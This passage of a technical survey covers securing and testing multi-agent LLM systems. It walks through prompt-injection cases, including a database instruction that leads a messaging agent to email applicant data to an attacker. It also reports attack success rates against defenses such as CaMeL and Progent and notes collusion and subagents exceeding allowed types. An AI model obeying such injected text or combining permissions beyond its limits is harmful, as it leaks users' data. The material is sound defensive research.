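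$$v_C = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \bar{m}_C = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m_C(x).$$

When OpenAI's Codex is set to ask for approval, it can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user's approval. This makes $v_C$ 597/599, or 0.997, and $\bar{m}_C$ (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597, or 1.47. Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, but $\bar{m}_C$ falls to 1 because the agent no longer needs anyone's consent.

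### A policy for a refund agent

Suppose a shop has an agent that may refund only the customer it is talking to, pay at most $100 and send no email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. In a simplified version of their notation, the shop's policy might be:

```
allow   get_order      when order_id in [12345, 12388]
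allow   issue_refund   when order_id in [12345, 12388]
                       and amount > 0 and amount <= 100
forbid  send_email
```

Ordinary code fills in the order numbers when the customer logs in, so nothing the customer writes can change them. The software applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The last line is therefore redundant for now, but it would stop a later "allow" rule from accidentally permitting email.

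| Customer's request | Call the agent attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the $40 cable in order 12345 | `issue_refund(12345, 40)` | Allowed |
| Refund my sister's order, 20871, for $60 | `issue_refund(20871, 60)` | Blocked, because the order is not on the list |
| Refund $180 for order 12388 | `issue_refund(12388, 180)` | Blocked, because the amount is over $100 |

When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can explain it to the customer or pass the case to a person.

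The third request also reveals a gap. If the agent tries two refunds of $90, both succeed, because each check covers only one call. To cap the total, the payment system has to keep a running sum, or the software has to lower the limit to $10 after the first refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on combined actions as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

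The policy also can't determine whether a permitted refund is deserved, so a customer who falsely claims that a cable is faulty can still get $40. The policy doesn't cover what the agent writes either, so the agent could promise a refund it can't issue.

### Separating reading from acting

Enforced limits matter most when somebody is trying to manipulate the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can put this text in an email or web page that the agent will read during another task. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from its user.

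*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the defenses into three families. The first helps the model tell instructions from data, through special formatting or training. The second filters out suspicious text before the model reads it. The third enforces limits outside the model, and only these limits hold once the model has been fooled. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors from the second family and found that they often missed attacks and raised false alarms.

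The third kind of defense is simpler when the work is divided between an agent that reads the untrusted text but cannot act and another that can act but never reads that text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an email assistant. They selected the 649 of 22,899 known attacks that had worked against a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. They then split the assistant into a reader agent, which received the emails but had no tool for sending any, and an actor agent, which had the sending tool but saw only the reader's summaries.

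| Setup | Successful attacks, of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 |
| Reader and actor | 2 |
| Reader and actor, with structured summaries | 0 |

The summaries had fixed fields for the sender, subject, content and required actions. The split contributed more than the format did. But the attacks were chosen because they had already succeeded once, so some might have failed on a second try even without a defense. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries. It did no harm in this test, but Cheng and Tsao did not try attacks written to survive summarizing.

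### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from decisions more strictly. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, Anna:

1. A privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to Anna.
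2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter tracks which values came from the notes. Before each tool call, it checks whether the security policy permits those values to be used there.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't cause a second email, because the program sends only one. The notes can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program took Anna's address from the notes, an attacker could replace it, so the policy check in step 4 is necessary.

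The main drawback is that the privileged model has to write the whole program before any tool has returned a result. The tool descriptions give it the format of each result but not the content. That works for sending notes but is poorly suited to debugging, where each result determines what to try next. Better planning can recover some of the loss. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent that operates a computer screen solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts under a basic version of CaMeL. It solved 35 when the planner organized each step as observing, verifying and then acting. Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), checks every possible path through the program against security rules before running it.

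Progent gives up CaMeL's strict separation so that the agent can adapt. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, so a model proposes a wider policy, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that account. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

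A model writes these policies, but a separate logic program decides which changes need approval. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An attacker who fools the policy-writing model can't widen the agent's permissions without somebody's approval. In the tests, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

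The table shows results from AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks with planted injections. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (*Twin Agent*, 2026) ran the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shi and colleagues ran those with GPT-4o.

| Defense | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.9% | 0.1% |
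| None | GPT-4o | – | 39.9% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | About the same as with none | 1.0% |

CaMeL's completion rate is low partly because Hu and colleagues allowed it 3 attempts at a working program instead of the usual 10. The rate in the original paper was about 35%.

The Progent figure is for a user who approves every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent also does not stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes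 when writing such policies by hand.

Twin Agent instead relaxes the separation through an explorer agent, which reads everything, including the acting agent's history, and sends the acting agent only short hints about what to do next. Hints are limited to 100 characters, which leaves little room for a persuasive attack, and a detector screens each one. On software repair with GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 0.0% and the share of bugs fixed stayed about the same, but the cost roughly doubled.

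The design offers no guarantee, however. When Hu and colleagues wrote attacks specifically for it, 11 of 232 (4.7%) succeeded. The acting agent also completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. CaMeL's stricter separation may be worth the lost tasks for a payment system, but Twin Agent looks like the better choice where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

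Protecting each agent does not necessarily protect the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One could read a database of job applicants, another could send email and Slack messages, and the third, an orchestrator, connected them. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

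The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original programs. But the orchestrator included the summary, which contained the injected instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. The system as a whole could both read the database and send email, although no single agent could do both.

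The researchers also prove that this weakness is general. It affects any tree of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass tool results to one another. In every such tree, the untrusted data can change the system's plan for at least one user request, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into instructions and data, and the receiving agent's planner cannot see the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another.

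On a separate set of industrial tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The defenses could also help these two models the least, since attacks on them succeeded only 0.0% and 1.5% of the time without any defense. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested.

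Agents can also combine their permissions without an attacker. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource, then

$$(\text{employee}, \text{salaries}) \notin R, \qquad (\text{agent}, \text{salaries}) \in R.$$

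A check on the agent alone would allow the request. The database should instead require that both the agent and the employee have permission.

The requester can be another agent. A search agent without a refund tool might ask the refund agent to pay a customer, and the refund agent might treat the request as legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language models especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. *Delegation Without Trust* recommends making the authority for every request traceable to a person who granted it. The shop's policy works similarly, since its list of orders comes from the customer's login and stays the same whichever agent asks.

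An agent may also be able to start a more powerful one. In Claude Code, a developer can list the types of subagent that the main agent may start. Such a list has no effect in a subagent's own definition, so that subagent can also start types that aren't on it.

Adding an agent therefore doesn't necessarily divide power. Chen and colleagues distinguish copying authority from separating it. If a bank lets one agent make payments and then adds a second with the same power, either can pay alone. If instead one agent can only request payments and the other can only approve them, every payment needs both. In the programming tools they tested, subagents often had the same authority as the main agent.

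### Drexler's case for bounded services

The idea of limiting AI systems to narrow roles is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a collection of bounded AI services could do everything people might want from a single general agent. Each service would carry out a particular task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources.

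The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services. If somebody needs a task done that no service covers, the system builds one that does. AI services can speed up AI research in the same way, without a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler concluded that people could have very capable AI without building an agent that pursues broad goals of its own over a long period.

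One objection is that a general agent would be more efficient. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise people, because they don't have to wait for human decisions and can choose the actions and data from which they learn most. Information lost at handoffs is another reason to expect one agent to do better.

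Drexler's framework allows services that act autonomously within a bounded task, which answers part of Branwen's objection. Drexler also argued that anyone able to build a general agent could use the same abilities to provide services. Current systems partly support both sides. Companies sell AI for bounded tasks, but usually by using one general model in many roles, because that is cheaper than developing a separate system for each. In the controlled comparisons described earlier, dividing the work often brought no gain.

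The other objection is that individually harmless services might together act like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid, especially if an orchestrator plans over long periods and calls on all the others. Drexler replied that developers can make collusion difficult by using systems with different designs, training and information, and by controlling how they communicate.

Many current systems lack these safeguards because their agents are copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion in the market experiments. The evidence for controlling communication is stronger, since multi-CaMeL restored a guarantee that had failed when each agent was protected separately. But that guarantee covers only injected instructions, in systems where every agent below the orchestrator has exactly one parent. It does not cover agents that communicate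 as peers or share a workspace, or an orchestrator that plans something harmful.

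## Testing the system, tracing failures and removing agents

A system can stay within its permissions and still send a customer the wrong answer. A developer can test one role, one handoff, or the whole job to find out how often that happens.

### Why good parts can make a bad system

In the support system described earlier, a role test would give the order subagent a hundred order numbers and check its reports against the database. A handoff test would give the diagnosis subagent the assignments it receives in practice and check whether it can still find the fault. A system test would send a customer's message and grade the final reply and any action taken, such as a refund.

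The role test would miss the wrong-voltage charger because the order subagent reports the right product, status and date, which is all the test checks. A handoff test would catch the omission only if some of its cases depend on an earlier purchase. Few developers would think to include such cases in advance, so failures in system tests are a good source of new handoff tests.

High scores for each role can also add up to a mediocre system. Suppose a job needs five agents, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If their failures are independent and every part is needed, the whole job succeeds with probability

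$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If a system needs all five of its agents to succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, the system succeeds about 77% of the time when their failures are independent. Raising that to 95% would require each agent to succeed about 99% of the time. Failures may not be independent, however. With agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the system's success rate can range from 75%, if no two agents ever fail on the same case, to 95%, if all five fail on the same cases. Handoffs lower the result further. If each of the four handoffs passes on what the next agent needs 97% of the time, the 77% falls to 68.5%, and testing each agent separately would not reveal the drop.

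Role tests also tend to use clean inputs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the chain produced a confident forecast. Tests that gave each agent good evidence would have missed this failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise says that accidents in engineered systems can arise from interactions between components that each work as designed.

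Large companies often don't test the whole system. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of advice from Anthropic, describes companies in which each team tunes its own subagent and nobody measures the overall result. Anthropic suggests that a central team maintain the tests of the whole system, and that about ten example tasks with known good results are enough to start. Ten tasks will expose a badly broken system, but a system that fails on one request in ten would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

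### Fourteen types of failure

When a system test fails, the developer needs to find the cause. The most widely used list of possible causes comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Experts read 150 of the records without preset categories, noted what had gone wrong, and grouped their notes into types. Several of them then labeled the same runs independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. A language model used the finished list to label all 1,642 runs.

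Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The experts reached a kappa of 0.88. The model matched their labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is so high because most types are absent from most runs, so two labelers who nearly always answer "absent" will usually agree.

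The table gives each type's share of all the failures found. One run can contain several.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeats steps already finished | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
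| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ends too early | 6.2% |

(An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 runs, put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Some later papers still quote those figures, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).)

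These shares don't measure the harm done by dividing work among agents. A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or act against its own reasoning, and the study has no single-agent runs for comparison. The share for withheld information is under 1%, although agents in the hidden-profile experiments regularly failed to mention the facts that mattered. The share is probably low partly because an omission is hard to see in a record. To label one, a reader has to know what the agent knew and realize that it was important.

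The number of visible faults also varies widely between systems. *MASIF* (2026) used a judge model to check 1,828 runs step by step, 1,048 of them from the Cemri collection, for what the researchers call "implicit failures". On general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o, the judge flagged 33 in MetaGPT's 21 runs but only one in ChatDev's 42. Nineteen of the ChatDev runs failed, yet a developer reading their records would have found almost nothing to fix.

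### What has changed with newer models

Most of the runs in the table used models from the GPT-4o period. Rerunning the same frameworks on the same tasks with current models would be the clearest way to learn which failures better models have reduced. The 2026 studies changed the models, systems and tasks together, so they provide only weak evidence of this.

Verification failures seem to have persisted. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, found them common on software repair in every arrangement it tested. Anthropic, however, reports that capable orchestrators, such as those running on Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their subagents' work without a separate verifier. Both findings can be true, because a model that can check its work may still not do so.

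Misalignment between agents appears to depend heavily on how they communicate. In *Ask Your Advisor*, the agent often ignored advice when it did not control when the advice came. Such failures were less common on another benchmark, τ²-bench. A judge model labeled the failures, and a human check agreed with it on the main cause in 35 of 40 runs.

Some of the design failures may disappear when each agent keeps a private context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such agents and finds no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations, which together make up 20.7% of the failures in the table. But its list concentrates on failures between agents, so it may leave out cases where an agent repeats its own work. Private contexts also bring new problems. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

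So none of the three groups has clearly shrunk because models improved. Agents in daily use can also fail in ways that tests of the final answer rarely reveal. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalog of 63 incidents from working deployments, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted token budgets. Other industry lists include scheduled jobs that never start and requests that time out. An ordinary monitoring program can detect most of these failures without a language model.

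### Finding the step that went wrong

A label such as "checks too little" does not tell a developer which agent to change. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step failure attribution, and they define the responsible step in at least two ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed:

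$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

Under the two definitions, different agents can be responsible for the same failed run. In the charger example, the earliest error is the order subagent's summary, which left out the charger, so the order subagent is responsible under the first definition. The run could still have succeeded after that if the orchestrator had asked about earlier purchases. Failure became inevitable only when the orchestrator sent its reply, so the orchestrator is responsible under the second definition.

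*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failed runs have several plausible causes, so a test with one correct answer is misleading. It asks for a set of steps that could have caused the failure, with a reason for each. This is often more useful to a developer. The charger failure, for example, has at least three possible remedies: a fuller order summary, an orchestrator that asks follow-up questions, or a diagnosis subagent that can look up past purchases.

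Automatic methods for tracing failures have had limited success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 study that collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts label the causes. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases. In a system with three agents, a random guess would be right a third of the time. The best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. These scores are more than a year old and current models probably do better, but a developer should still treat an automatic diagnosis as a suggestion.

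People also find the work difficult. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), labelers at first reached a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and fine distinctions between types. Clearer procedures help. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had two people label each of 1,184 failed runs by programming agents, with help from a language model, and their kappa was 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels. Runs in the paper's full collection averaged about 35 steps, so labeling them takes a lot of reading. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reduces the work by having a model answer the same questions as the human labeler. Two models using it agreed on 91% of labels, with a kappa of 0.82.

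People often mistake the last visible error for the cause of a failure. A payment system may reject a refund because another agent wrote the wrong order number ten steps earlier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends working back to the first failure for which the record has evidence. It also recommends building the list of failure types from one's own system instead of starting with a published list.

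Reading a record can suggest a cause, but changing something and running the system again is a better test. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoVer, that works this way. A developer could do the same by hand:

1. Restore the saved state just before the suspected step.
2. Continue from there ten times without any change.
3. Correct the suspected message, for example by adding the charger to the order summary, and continue ten more times.
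4. Compare the results. If two of the unchanged runs succeed and nine of the corrected ones do, the message was very probably a cause. If two succeed in each version, look elsewhere.

The unchanged runs are necessary because a second attempt may succeed by luck. The same technique can produce training data. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to trace failures. Some of the training data came from runs in which they had deliberately inserted a fault, so they knew where the fault was.

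### Testing whether an agent earns its place

When failures keep turning up at the same handoff, the developer can try removing the handoff. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to consider folding many of their subagents back into the main agent. The subagent's instructions become a skill, and its actions become tools. The procedure, as KIberblick summarizes it, goes roughly like this:

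1. **Measure the current system.** Run the system tests and record the result, cost and time for every case.
2. **Start with closely linked agents.** Good candidates wait for one another's results, use the same data, or usually run together.
3. **Let the main agent keep the conversation.** If specialists currently take over from one another, first have the main agent call them as tools. This gives a basis for comparison without a full rewrite.
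4. **Fold in one agent at a time.** Then run the same cases again.
5. **Compare case by case.** If 80 of 100 cases passed before and 81 pass now, seven may have broken while eight others started working.
6. **Run every case several times.** In one of Anthropic's examples, a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. A fault that appears half the time will escape a single run half the time, but it will escape five runs only about 3% of the time.

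In the customer support example, the merged version was faster, but one of its procedures broke. The main agent answered a question about a delivery date without looking it up, whereas the old system had checked the date through the shipping specialist. A separate agent can therefore be useful just because it forces a lookup. A rule in the main agent's instructions might also force one, though the developer would have to test that too.

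### The case for folding agents in

Anthropic says a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a group of subagents or one agent with everything in its prompt in comparisons across several companies' systems, and was often cheaper and faster. One customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system. Another had about a dozen specialists in one customer-facing agent, which made it slow and its style hard to keep consistent.

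This is weak evidence by itself, because the customers are anonymous and the article promotes Anthropic's migration tools. However, it agrees with most of the controlled comparisons. KIberblick also reports that the testing company Vals AI found in October 2026 that teams of agents cost much more and their results were hardly any better.

Anthropic thinks many of these designs copy a company's organization chart, with one subagent per team. Others have an intent classifier, a fixed series of reasoning steps and separate branches for different kinds of customers, but the model no longer needs most of these. One clear system prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would often cover most of the work. An earlier guide mentions teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

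Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a reason to repeat the test with each new model. The software around a model reflects assumptions about what the model can't do, and those assumptions go out of date. For example, Anthropic's rule of thumb for when a prompt has too many tool definitions had risen to 30 to 50 by October 2026, about twice the January figure.

Shopping tasks are hard to divide among agents. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* introduced a design for shopping assistants, and 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese news report, explains why it has one main agent. A request to return an item may require the order history, the current cart and the product catalog. Separate agents would each have to fetch the same data or keep passing the request back and forth. In this design, instructions that apply to at least a third of the traffic go into the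 system prompt, and the rest become skills. The report also says that shoppers were 60% more likely to complete a purchase with this design, but it does not compare one agent with several.

Neubig made a similar argument in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written in the GPT-4o period and based on experience with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. The article's example of a multi-agent system is CodeR, which has separate agents to plan, reproduce a bug, find the faulty files, edit them and verify the fix. The verifier can't search for other affected files, because only the fault-finding agent has the tools for that. A fixed division of roles works well only when the problem matches it.

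OpenHands instead gave one agent a few general tools for writing code, running code and browsing the web. These cover most of what the specialists could do. Combining the instructions is harder. OpenHands joined all the prompts, which Neubig acknowledged costs more and can distract the model. Neubig proposed retrieving only the instructions relevant to each task, which is close to what skills now do. Neubig reports no measurements, but later practice has largely taken the same approach.

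Other developers have reached similar conclusions. Willison (2026) warns against splitting work among dozens of specialist subagents, because their main value is saving space in the main agent's context. *Building an internal agent* reports that subagents were not particularly important when first added to a company's system, but became very useful later, when ordinary code ran the workflow and called a model for one specific decision. Subagents were also rare in the Claude Code and Codex sessions described earlier.

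### When to keep a separate agent

Anthropic and Neubig would each keep a separate agent in some cases. The table lists those cases and, for each, a result that would justify keeping the agent.

| Reason to keep the agent | What the tests should show |
|---|---|
| The main agent's context gets too long | Accuracy falls on long cases after folding |
| Several searches can run at the same time | The divided system is faster or finds more |
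| Tools or instructions conflict | The merged agent picks wrong tools, even after the developer has rewritten their descriptions |
| The agent checks other agents' work | More faults reach the user without it |
| The agent has private information or special permissions | The merged agent can do something that the main agent should not be able to do |
| The agents act for different people | One person's data or wishes affect another's results |

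The shopping design makes one further exception when a company already has a mature agent for a strictly regulated service. The main agent then transfers the customer completely to that agent and does not switch back and forth within a session.

Accuracy tests alone could lead a developer to remove an agent that is there for security. The email assistant that Cheng and Tsao split into a reader and an actor would probably handle mail at least as well with one agent, but it would lose its protection against injected instructions. Before merging such agents, a developer should add attack cases to the system tests, and keep the agents separate if any attack succeeds against the merged version.
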